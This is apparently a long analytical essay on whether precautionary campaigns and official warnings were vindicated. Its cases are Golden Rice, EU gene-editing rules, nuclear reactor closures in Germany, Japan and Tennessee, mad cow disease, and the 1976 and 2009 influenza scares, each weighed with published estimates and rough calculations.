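The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in July 2021, before any other country had done so. The rice's developer, the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), points out that regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had completed safety assessments in 2018. The American regulator also said that the rice contained too little beta-carotene to justify a nutritional claim on American labels.

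MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others asked the courts to intervene. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and stopped the release of both Golden Rice and Bt aubergine until the government supplied proof of safety and of compliance with the law. It relied partly on the precautionary principle, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty", a standard no crop could meet if it means proof of zero risk. It also found that, when PhilRice applied, the committee assessing one trial site lacked the local elected official the rules required. That was a breach, but it is not evidence that the rice is dangerous.

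According to the Inquirer, the court also froze all new GM applications, but that August it limited its order to the two crops, which still could not be grown commercially. The country's national science academy said the ruling delayed the crops unnecessarily (NAST PHL's *766 more national scientists academicians and top scientists signed*). PhilRice appealed, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Filipino farmers meanwhile grow GM maize on 741,000 hectares, and in April 2026 regulators approved a GM rice with extra iron and zinc.

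### Europe's rules on gene editing

Newer techniques can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the bloc's strict GM law covered such plants too. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted looser rules, which it had provisionally agreed with member governments in December 2025.

According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the rules divide plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs) into two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and regulators will treat them like conventional plants after checking that they qualify. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and will still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the existing GM law. Companies can patent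 the plants, subject to safeguards meant to keep seed affordable. Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

The rules will apply two years after they enter into force, so no earlier than mid-2028. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1, however small the genetic change. Those two traits led to resistant weeds and insects. Crops such as low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes can still qualify for the lighter rules.

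## Natural experiments: what followed when anti-nuclear movements won

Economists had to guess how much good Golden Rice would have done without the delay, because farmers had never grown it. But campaigns against nuclear power closed plants that were already running. Power companies record how much electricity each plant generates, so researchers can see which other plants generated more after a closure and look for effects on people's health.

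### The movements and their warnings

Opposition to nuclear power became a mass movement in Europe in the 1970s. In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, and the state government eventually dropped the plan. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to open a finished plant at Zwentendorf. Opponents won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than 3 million, and the plant never opened. Italians voted against nuclear power in November 1987, 18 months after the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine, and Italy shut its last reactors by 1990. Ukrainian campaigners won a five-year moratorium on new plants in 1990, as The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* recounts, but parliament lifted it in 1993 during an energy shortage.

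Germany took longer. A centre-left government agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010. Merkel reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Eight of Germany's 17 reactors had shut for good by that August, and the last three closed in April 2023.

The movements warned of catastrophic accidents, waste that would stay dangerous for many thousands of years, the spread of nuclear weapons, and radiation from plants operating normally. Many people also distrusted those in charge. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the public came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption, secrecy and a system that left decisions to very few people.

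### Coal and imports in Germany

The German reactor closures of 2011 come close to a natural experiment, because they were prompted by an earthquake and tsunami in Japan, not by German air pollution or demand for electricity. But fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power were changing at the same time, so simply comparing coal burning before and after the closures would be misleading.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate what would have happened without the phase-out. They found that coal plants and net electricity imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by local air pollution.

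An earlier version of the study gave a higher cost. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* reports that it valued the extra deaths at $8.7 billion a year, at $7.9 million per life, which implies about 1,100 deaths a year. A rough calculation from the lost output gives a similar number:

added deaths = lost nuclear output × share replaced by coal × deaths per unit of coal power

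In the years after the first closures, German reactors generated about 50 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year less than in 2010. Suppose coal replaced 70% of this. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that air pollution from European coal power killed about 25 people per TWh. Then

50 × 0.7 × 25 = 875 deaths a year

Their range for deaths per TWh ran from about 6 to 98, so the total could be anywhere from about 200 to 3,400 deaths. Nobody can identify the people who died, because these figures come from dose-response models like those for sulphur dioxide. The earlier version's estimate is too low because it counted only residents of Germany, although wind carries smoke across borders and some of the replacement power came from plants abroad.

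Besides its health effects, Germany's nuclear phase-out had a direct financial cost, which Keppler estimated in *Impacts of German Nuclear Phase-Out* at €58 billion over the reactors' remaining lives. Replacing their 1,804 TWh would cost €75.8 billion instead of €30.2 billion, and higher prices would cost consumers another €12.6 billion, though Keppler noted that this last figure depends heavily on assumptions.

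Campaigners for nuclear power give much larger totals. WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* claims that the phase-out has probably killed more than 20,000 people, and that fossil fuels replaced about 800 TWh of nuclear power and released 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, close to what a coal plant emits, which implies that gas and cleaner imports replaced little of the nuclear power. The group's longer report, *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025), adds a cost of nearly €57 billion for emission allowances. It applies the September 2025 price of €78 a tonne to emissions from years when an allowance often cost less than €10. Much of that money would also have gone to governments, making it more a transfer within society than a loss to it.

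### Electricity prices in Japan

Japan gradually shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and imported more fossil fuel. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that household electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions and much less in others, partly because some regions had relied more on nuclear power. People facing higher prices used less electricity, and more of them died during very cold weather.

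The researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which had 28% of the population. At the same rate, the whole country would have had about 4,600. The national figure is only a guess, because rural households more often heat their homes with kerosene.

They concluded that higher prices had killed more people than the accident. By their figures, the evacuation killed 1,232 people and radiation might eventually kill about 130. That total is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths from higher prices in the cities, so the conclusion depends on deaths elsewhere in Japan. The official count of deaths linked to the disaster's aftermath in Fukushima prefecture has since passed 2,300, which makes the comparison even closer. When the paper appeared in a journal in 2021, its abstract no longer included the claim.

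People also used less electricity because the government had asked everyone to save power after the earthquake, so some would have turned down the heating even if prices had not risen. The estimate is therefore good evidence that expensive electricity can kill people in winter, but weak evidence of how many deaths the shutdown caused.

### Coal and birth weight in Tennessee

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led American regulators to inspect nuclear plants more strictly. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, shut all five reactors at its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah plants. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied the 18 months before and after the shutdown.

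Before the shutdown, the two nuclear plants had generated about 1,800 gigawatt-hours a month. The TVA's coal plants appeared to replace all of it, but some increased their output much more than others. Severnini could therefore compare counties where the local coal plant generated much more power after 1985 with counties where its output barely changed. If birth weights fell only where output rose sharply, the smoke was a likely cause.

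The Paradise plant in Kentucky took on about a quarter of the extra power generation. Babies born in its county after the shutdown weighed 134 grams (about 4% of the earlier average) less than would otherwise be expected, and pregnancies were about half a week shorter.

That result depends on a single county. The air around the Cumberland plant in Tennessee grew dirtier by a similar amount, but Severnini found no clear fall in birth weight there. He suggested that particles harm babies only above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, a level the air exceeded around Paradise but not around Cumberland. He may be right, but something else could have lowered birth weights around Paradise. The effect was also suspiciously large, implying that each extra microgram cut birth weight by 11 grams, compared with about 2 to 4 grams in the earlier studies he cited.

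A drought also cut the TVA's hydroelectric output by about 5,000 gigawatt-hours in 1985. The average loss of about 420 gigawatt-hours a month was nearly a quarter of the lost nuclear output. Severnini adjusted for rainfall and temperature, but some of the extra coal power may still have replaced hydroelectric rather than nuclear power.

The reactors also had real faults, so running them unrepaired was not a safe alternative to coal. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and an independent review concluded that Sequoyah's reactors could not be safely shut down in an accident.

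Opponents of nuclear power argue that closing reactors improves infant health. CounterPunch's *Closing Nuclear Reactors Means Big Improvements in Local Infant Health* (2025) reports that 15 infants died in the Michigan county around the Palisades plant in its last five years of operation, and only four in the two and a half years after it closed. At the old rate, seven or eight deaths would have been expected, and chance alone would produce four or fewer about 13% of the time. Severnini's study has faults, but it includes a comparison group, far more births and a measured rise in pollution.

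### The plants nobody built

Far more reactors went unbuilt than were closed. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimated that the slowdown in construction after Chernobyl had led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They used satellite measurements from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how much each nuclear plant reduces air pollution, and a standard formula to convert pollution into years of life lost.

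Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* gives the other half of the calculation. The economists extended the earlier trend in construction and concluded that Chernobyl had prevented 389 plants, each of which would have saved more than 800,000 years of life:

389 × 818,000 ≈ 318 million

The number of missing plants is the weakest part of the calculation. Only about 440 reactors operate worldwide today, so the calculation assumes that the fast growth of the 1970s and early 1980s would have continued for decades. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* argues that the accident was only one of several causes of the decline. American companies had ordered no new reactors since 1978, because construction costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. If costs and weak demand would have stopped two thirds of the 389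 plants anyway, the estimated loss falls to about 106 million years of life.

Building costs were partly linked to the opposition, though. Makarin and colleagues describe regulators changing the requirements during construction, which delayed plants and made them more expensive. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, compared power plants around the world and found that the economics of nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants varied with how much power local governments had. We would expect this if local opposition affected costs, but countries with strong local governments differ in many other ways.

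Environmental campaigners also had powerful allies. After Chernobyl, American politicians who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, and newspapers with more fossil-fuel advertising published more articles against it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions made more anti-nuclear speeches. These patterns make it harder to blame the whole slowdown on the movement, though they do not prove that money changed anyone's mind.

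The slowdown may even have made nuclear power less safe. With few new plants to replace them, old reactors ran past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such reactors had more accidents. They warned that the figure of 318 million "should not be interpreted literally" and said they could not calculate the benefit of avoiding meltdowns.

### Accident risk, replacement fuel and renewables

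For Germany, the reply about building costs carries little weight, because the plants already existed. Avoided accidents are a more serious matter. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of about 15,000 years, with two accidents at the top of the international severity scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the chance of such an accident at one of the eight German reactors was

8 × 2 / 15,000 ≈ 0.1% a year

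If an accident cost €200 billion, roughly the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, the expected loss was about €200 million a year, far below the €3 billion to €8 billion that Jarvis and colleagues estimated as the annual cost of closure. Two accidents are too few to establish the rate, but even a rate four times higher leaves the expected loss below €1 billion a year. At the original rate, an accident would have to cost nearly €3 trillion for closure to break even at the lower estimate. People who care more about avoiding the worst case than about the average can still prefer closure, but it probably causes additional deaths in an ordinary year.

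Defenders of the phase-out also say that burning coal was a separate decision, since Germany could have closed its coal plants first. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated that gas causes about 3 deaths per TWh, so replacing the same 35 TWh with gas would have caused roughly 100 deaths a year instead of 875. The choice of fuel accounts for almost nine tenths of the harm in this calculation. But a grid that suddenly loses its reactors has to use whatever plants are idle. *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality*, an American simulation, found that a mixture of coal, gas and oil filled the gap. Governments share the blame for the deaths, but campaigners who demanded quick closures could have foreseen that more coal would be burned.

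A third defence is that the phase-out hastened the growth of wind and solar power. By 2017 German renewables produced about 110 TWh a year more than in 2010. To offset 35 TWh of extra coal power, the closures would have had to cause about a third of that growth. This seems unlikely, because the government kept the same renewables target after deciding to close the reactors. Its plan of September 2010, which extended the reactors' lives, had already set a target of 35% renewable electricity by 2020.

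The broader movement has a better claim to credit. The government that agreed to the first phase-out in 2000 also passed generous subsidies for renewable power that year, and German demand later helped make solar panels cheap everywhere. Those benefits could outweigh all the harm from the closures. But they came mainly from the subsidies, which Germany could have kept without closing its reactors.

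### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Several governments have since changed their minds. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, although two more Belgian reactors closed later that year. Switzerland's government proposed in August 2025 to lift its ban on new plants, and Italy's cabinet approved a bill that October to prepare for a return to nuclear power. Germany has not reopened any of its reactors.

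Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. That August, about three quarters of those voting in a referendum supported restarting it if regulators found it safe, but too few people took part for the result to count. In January 2026 the company that owns the wrecked Fukushima plant restarted a reactor elsewhere in Japan, the company's first restart since the disaster. That same month, South Korea's government confirmed plans for two new reactors.

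These decisions do not show that the old warnings were wrong, because a country can accept an accident risk it once rejected when the alternatives get worse. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had made imported gas expensive and unreliable, and governments also wanted to cut carbon emissions and expected demand for electricity to grow.

### The warnings and the response

Chernobyl and Fukushima confirmed the warning that reactors could have catastrophic accidents, but the death tolls were lower than many opponents had feared. A United Nations-backed group projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths from radiation among the people most exposed to Chernobyl, although some other estimates are several times higher. At the historical accident rate, the eight reactors Germany closed would most likely have run for decades without a major accident, so their closure does not count as an averted disaster.

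Opponents were right that governments would struggle to find permanent sites for waste, and Germany still has none for its spent fuel. No one yet knows whether the waste will harm people thousands of years from now. The fear that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons had some basis, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But about 30 countries have nuclear power and only nine have nuclear weapons, so predictions that the weapons would spread widely were exaggerated.

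The claim that nuclear plants cause large amounts of cancer in normal operation is unfounded, but whether they have a smaller effect is unresolved. In 2007 German researchers reported that children under five who lived within 5 kilometres of a nuclear plant were about twice as likely to develop leukaemia. The finding was based on 37 cases over 24 years. The radiation from the plants was less than a thousandth of the natural background, and nobody has explained the result.

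Even where the warnings were right, closing sound reactors while coal plants kept running probably did more harm than good. The German evidence is the strongest, because the estimated deaths from coal would have to be many times too high for the avoided accident risk to outweigh them. The case against stopping unbuilt plants is weaker, since many would have been too expensive to finish. Zwentendorf, however, was already finished when Austria voted, and its owners replaced it with a plant at nearby Dürnrohr that burned coal until 2019.

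## Disease counts and official inquiries: mad cow disease and two influenza scares

When a new disease appears, health officials have only a few weeks or months of case counts, whereas analysts had records from thousands of reactor-years by the time Germany closed its reactors. The public wants to know at once whether it is in danger. British officials gave reassurances about mad cow disease that proved wrong. American officials vaccinated millions of people in 1976 against an influenza pandemic that never came. In 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic that killed far fewer people than the three before it. Inquiries later examined all three responses, so there are good records of what officials knew when they spoke.

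### From cattle feed to the minister's burger

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is always fatal to cattle and leaves tiny holes in their brains. British government vets identified it in November 1986. It is almost certainly caused by a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold too. An animal can carry a prion disease for years before showing symptoms.

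Cattle caught BSE from their feed. Rendering plants turned slaughterhouse waste into meat and bone meal, which feed companies used as cheap protein. The remains of one infected cow could infect others, whose remains then went into more feed. Government scientists had worked this out by the end of 1987, and in July 1988 ministers banned feeding such protein to cattle and sheep.

Ministers also asked a committee under the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood whether BSE threatened people. The committee reasoned from scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any sign that it infected humans. In its February 1989 report, the committee judged it "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong.

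In November 1989 the government went further than the committee had recommended and banned brain, spinal cord and several other kinds of cattle offal from human food in England and Wales. Later research suggested that the brain and spinal cord hold about 90% of the infectious material in a cow with symptoms.

The comparison with scrapie soon looked weaker. In May 1990 scientists confirmed a similar disease in a pet cat, although nobody had ever found a cat with scrapie. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to restore confidence in beef by eating a burger on camera and offering one to his four-year-old daughter. Southwood's committee had also predicted 17,000 to 20,000 cattle cases in the whole epidemic, but the count passed 20,000 by the end of 1990 and eventually exceeded 180,000.

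In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef, a statement he later told the BBC was a mistake (BBC, *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE*, 2000). On 20 March 1996 he told Parliament that ten people, all under 42, had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease. The most likely explanation was that they had eaten infected beef products before the offal ban. A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef. In 1997 researchers found that material from patients and material from cattle produced the same pattern of disease when injected into mice, which left little doubt that the human and cattle diseases were linked.

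### How the uncertainty disappeared

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led a 30-month inquiry into BSE that reported in October 2000. According to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, the inquiry found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing alarm, so they kept saying that beef was safe without explaining that BSE might infect people.

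The inquiry showed how a cautious scientific opinion had turned into a guarantee. Southwood's committee had not made clear how much its conclusion depended on the comparison with scrapie. Ministers and officials quoted the words "most unlikely" but left out the warning about what would follow if that judgement was wrong. They treated the report as settled science for years, even as new evidence undermined it. The Independent reported that advisers also repeatedly toned down their assessments to avoid alarming people.

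The reassurance made the precautions less effective. Officials had presented the offal ban as an extra measure that was hardly necessary, so slaughterhouse workers had little reason to think that a missed piece of spinal cord could kill someone. Unannounced inspections in 1995 found spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat.

According to The Independent, the inquiry found that many people could see the risk but felt in their hearts that it would never happen. This resembles Dupuy's point that people can know about a catastrophe without believing in it. The inquiry concluded that "uncertainty can justify action", and that advisers should not weaken a risk assessment out of fear of the public's reaction.

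### Forecasts from 63 deaths to 136,000

After the 1996 announcement, researchers tried to predict how many people would die. In 1997 Simon Cousens and colleagues published scenarios that ranged from 75 to 80,000 cases. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues found that the deaths so far were compatible with an eventual total between 63 and 136,000.

The ranges were so wide because nobody knew how many people were infected or how long the disease took to appear. Suppose that everyone caught it in 1989, that ten people had fallen ill by 1996, and that incubation periods follow a bell curve. If the average incubation is 11 years with a standard deviation of 4, about 16% of cases will have appeared after seven years:

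10 / 0.16 ≈ 63 cases in total

If the average is 25 years with a standard deviation of 6, only about 0.135% will have appeared:

10 / 0.00135 ≈ 7,400 cases in total

The same ten patients could therefore be part of a small outbreak that was well under way or the first cases of a huge one, and researchers could only tell which by counting cases for more years.

British deaths from the new disease, called variant CJD, peaked at 28 in 2000, according to *Prion Diseases*. As the annual count fell, the largest epidemics became implausible. In 2003 Ghani's team lowered its best estimate to about 40 further deaths, with an upper limit of 540. There have been 57 since then. In all, 178 people in Britain have died of the disease, the last of them in 2016, and other countries have had about 50 cases.

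The total lies within the early ranges, but a forecast of anywhere from 63 to 136,000 deaths is very hard to prove wrong. Newspapers often reported the upper limits as though they were predictions. The limits were still useful, because ministers could see from them that a very large epidemic could not yet be ruled out.

### What the bans prevented

Because BSE takes about five years to develop in cattle, cases kept rising after the 1988 feed ban. They reached about 37,000 in 1992 and then fell to about 8,000 in 1996. More than 40,000 cattle born after the ban still developed BSE, mainly because mills made cattle feed with the same equipment as pig and poultry feed, which could legally contain meat and bone meal until 1996. A piece of infected brain the size of a peppercorn was enough to infect a cow.

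The effect of the offal ban on people is harder to measure. In 1996 Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated that people had eaten about 446,000 infected cattle before the ban and another 283,000 between the ban and the end of 1995. Suppose that all 178 deaths came from the first group, and that without the ban the second group would have been just as dangerous. The extra deaths would then have been

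178 × 283,000 / 446,000 ≈ 113

This is only a rough guide, since later estimates of the number of infected cattle were higher and some victims probably caught the disease after the ban. The feed ban probably saved more lives, because it stopped an epidemic that was still growing. Nobody can say how many, because ministers would not have let BSE spread through the national herd indefinitely.

### Silent infection

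Variant CJD can be present in the appendix before symptoms appear, so researchers tested tens of thousands of appendixes removed for other reasons. The first survey found abnormal prion protein in about one person in 4,000, and the second in about one in 2,000, according to *Public health risks from subclinical variant CJD*. In a population of 60 million, the second figure would mean about 30,000 carriers, or roughly 170 for every person who has died of the disease.

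The third survey, *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices* (Gill, Spencer and colleagues, 2020), was meant as a comparison group. It used appendixes removed before 1980 or from people born after 1995, who should not have encountered BSE in their food. If BSE had caused the earlier results, this survey should have found nothing. *Variant CJD* reports that it found 7 positive samples out of 29,516, about one in 4,200, a rate close enough to the second survey's that the difference could have been due to chance.

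Gill's team suggested that people may have eaten infected beef before 1980 and after 1996. Alternatively, some people may have the abnormal protein for reasons unrelated to BSE, in which case the surveys overstate the number of silent infections. Either way, most carriers have not become ill.

The remaining worry is a second wave of cases among people with a different genetic make-up. *Conservation of vCJD Strain Properties After Extraction and In Vitro Propagation* notes that all but one of the confirmed and probable patients had the same version of the prion protein gene. The exception was the last British patient. In kuru, a prion disease once spread by funeral rites in Papua New Guinea, some people fell ill more than 40 years after exposure, and those with two different versions of the gene tended to have the longest incubation periods. Infected people without symptoms can also pass on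 variant CJD through their blood, and three of the British victims caught it from transfusions.

The warning that BSE could infect people was vindicated. The most extreme warnings were exaggerated, including the microbiologist Richard Lacey's 1990 warning that Britain could virtually lose a generation. A larger epidemic counts as averted, although nobody knows how large it would have been. The possibility of a second wave remains unresolved.

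### Fort Dix, 1976

In January 1976 hundreds of recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, a crowded US Army base in New Jersey. Most had that winter's ordinary influenza, but laboratories found a different virus in five of them. It resembled the swine influenza virus thought to descend from the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed between 1% and 3% of the world's population. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that the army eventually identified 13 cases of the swine virus, including one death. Blood tests suggested that about 230 recruits had been infected with it.

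The recruits had not been near pigs, so the virus must have passed from person to person. But the last known patient entered hospital on 9 February. Doctors then looked for the virus throughout New Jersey and found only ordinary influenza.

The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, a month after that last case. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains why the advisers were still worried. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and for once scientists had spotted a new strain early enough to make a vaccine before the next winter. But manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the year's production. If farmers slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, production could not restart for several months.

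David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced the programme with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines, beside him. Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, say that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a health department official raised it with the White House. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the affair for the health department in 1978, list the risk of "another 1918" among the assumptions behind Sencer's case.

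### The vaccine without a pandemic

That summer, trials showed that one dose did not protect children, and the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects. The refusal made many people suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine. Vaccination began on 1 October. Soon afterwards, three elderly people died after getting their injections at the same clinic.

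Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had killed them, and some deaths soon after vaccination were inevitable. If 5% of elderly people die each year and a million of them receive an injection, about 137 will die within a day of it by chance:

1,000,000 × 0.05 / 365 ≈ 137

Then doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. It seemed to be more common than usual among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme on 16 December. By then it had vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 cases. About one patient in twenty died, which implies more than 20 deaths.

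Sencer and Millar think it is still unclear whether the vaccine was the cause, but in 2003 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link. The vaccine trials were the largest ever held for influenza, but they involved only thousands of people, too few to reveal such a rare side effect. The vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed this risk if the virus had been spreading, but there was no pandemic and therefore no benefit.

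### What would have changed the plan?

In *Reflections*, a chapter of their 1978 study, Neustadt and Fineberg concentrate on a question that Russell Alexander, one of the vaccine advisers, had asked Sencer and that nobody answered: what evidence would make officials change course, when, and to what? The government reviewed the programme in June and July, but in March Ford had promised vaccination with no condition except uncertainty about whether a pandemic would come. As long as his officials told him that a pandemic was still possible, he had no grounds for changing the plan.

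Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer combined two decisions with different deadlines. The roosters made it urgent to decide whether to manufacture the vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and announced that vaccination would start after a second outbreak of a certain size.

They also wanted officials to put numbers on their judgments. Two advisers may both support vaccination for entirely different reasons, one because he expects a mild pandemic and the other because he thinks a severe one is possible but unlikely. If each has to give a probability, they will discover the disagreement and have to explain it. Sencer and his superior at the health department were proud of refusing to give a figure, so Ford had only a "strong possibility", with no number that anyone could check or revise.

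Sencer and Millar reply that influenza could have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. Edwin Kilbourne, another adviser, still defended immediate vaccination 30 years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a second outbreak. Whether that would have been fast enough depends on how quickly the virus would have spread. If an outbreak of 200 cases doubles every week, it reaches about 100,000 after nine weeks, a small share of the American population. If it doubles every four days, it reaches about 11 million in the same time.

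This is a serious objection to waiting for a second outbreak, but by October the virus had not appeared anywhere for eight months, despite an intensive search. A rule requiring officials to reconsider in September would have done little harm, since the vaccine was already in store.

The decision to manufacture the vaccine was easier to defend. The programme had a budget of $137 million. If there was a 2% chance of a pandemic, and the vaccine would have prevented 35,000 deaths in one (about half the American toll from the 1957 pandemic), the programme could be expected to save 700 lives at about $200,000 each. Sencer was right that a small chance of a pandemic could justify the cost, but that argument did not justify giving the injections after the chance had fallen much further.

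The claim that a pandemic was a strong possibility was exaggerated. The virus had disappeared long before anyone received the vaccine, so vaccination did not avert a disaster. Hansen and Tickner count the episode as a genuine false positive.

### Pandemic by definition: H1N1 in 2009

In April 2009 another new H1N1 influenza virus, also descended partly from pig viruses, began spreading in Mexico and the United States. The WHO had just revised its scale for such outbreaks.

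| WHO phase | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | An animal influenza virus caused at most scattered human cases or small clusters |
| 4 | The virus spread between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community |
| 5 | It did so in at least two countries in one WHO region |
| 6 (pandemic) | It did so in at least one country in another region too |

None of these phases depended on how many people the virus killed. The WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June. The declaration activated vaccine contracts that several European governments had signed in advance. France, for example, ordered 94 million doses for a population of about 65 million, because experts expected each person to need two. One dose turned out to be enough for most people, and only about 6 million people in France chose to be vaccinated. The government cancelled 50 million doses.

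*Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, June 2010) accused the WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the danger. It said that the response had wasted large sums and frightened people needlessly, and that secrecy had raised concerns about drug companies' influence. The WHO had refused to name the members of the emergency committee that advised it.

Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 affair, chaired the WHO's own review. Its report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), found no evidence of malfeasance but agreed with several of the criticisms. Keeping the committee members' names secret had fed suspicion. So had a WHO web page that described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", which the organisation changed without explanation. Its official definition had always concerned only spread.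 The WHO had also failed to give the public a consistent measure of severity. A draft of the review said the WHO had not managed its experts' potential conflicts of interest well, according to Medical Xpress (2011). The WHO had set up the review itself, but the review committee held open hearings, had access to internal documents and took evidence from Paul Flynn, the British politician who wrote the report behind the Assembly's resolution.

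The Assembly's main charge was partly unfair. When the WHO declared the pandemic, its director-general said she expected it to be of moderate severity, at least at first. Early reports conflicted. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) reports that events in Mexico and Argentina suggested a pandemic at least as bad as that of 1957, while New Zealand's winter figures pointed to a mild one. Governments had also spent years preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, so their plans assumed a very deadly virus.

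British planners did at least part of what Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended. In July 2009 they published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, then cut it to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as evidence came in. The official death toll was 457.

### Counting the dead

Critics of the WHO often cited the worldwide count of about 18,500 deaths, but this included only people whose infection a laboratory had confirmed. Most people who die of influenza never have a test, or have one too late for it to find the virus. Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic*, therefore built an estimate from several kinds of data. In outline,

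deaths = population × share who fell ill × share of the ill who died × regional adjustment

If 10% of a million people fall ill and 2 in every 10,000 of those who fall ill die, there are 20 deaths. In a region where people are three times as likely to die of lung infections, the adjusted figure is 60. After adding deaths from heart disease and strokes, the researchers estimated a total of 284,500 deaths.

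| Measure | Deaths worldwide |
|---|---|
| Laboratory-confirmed, April 2009 to August 2010 | 18,500 |
| Dawood and colleagues, first 12 months | 284,500 (151,700–575,400) |
| Simonsen and colleagues, lung-related deaths in 2009 only | 123,000–203,000 |
| Simonsen and colleagues, lung-related deaths in an average season before 2009 | 148,000–249,000 |

The regional adjustment is the weakest part of Dawood and colleagues' calculation. They placed 51% of the deaths in Africa and south-east Asia, but had no figures from either region for the share of patients who died. Simonsen and colleagues started from death records for countries with about 35% of the world's population. They also had to extrapolate to most poor countries, but their range for lung-related deaths overlaps with the earlier study's.

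Their records also help explain the anger in Europe. The Assembly was judging the pandemic from one of the places it had harmed least. Death rates in some countries in the Americas were almost 20 times those in most European countries.

By the number of deaths, 2009 resembled an ordinary influenza season, but the victims were much younger. Viboud, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost*, put the average age at death at 37, compared with about 76 in seasonal influenza. They estimated that the virus killed between 7,500 and 44,100 people in the United States in 2009 and cost between 334,000 and 1,973,000 years of life. At the lower end, that is

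334,000 / 7,500 ≈ 45 years per death

The low estimate is comparable to the toll of a bad ordinary flu season, and the high one exceeds that of the 1968 pandemic. CDC (2012) reports that deaths worldwide cut lives short by about three times as many years, on average, as deaths in a typical season.

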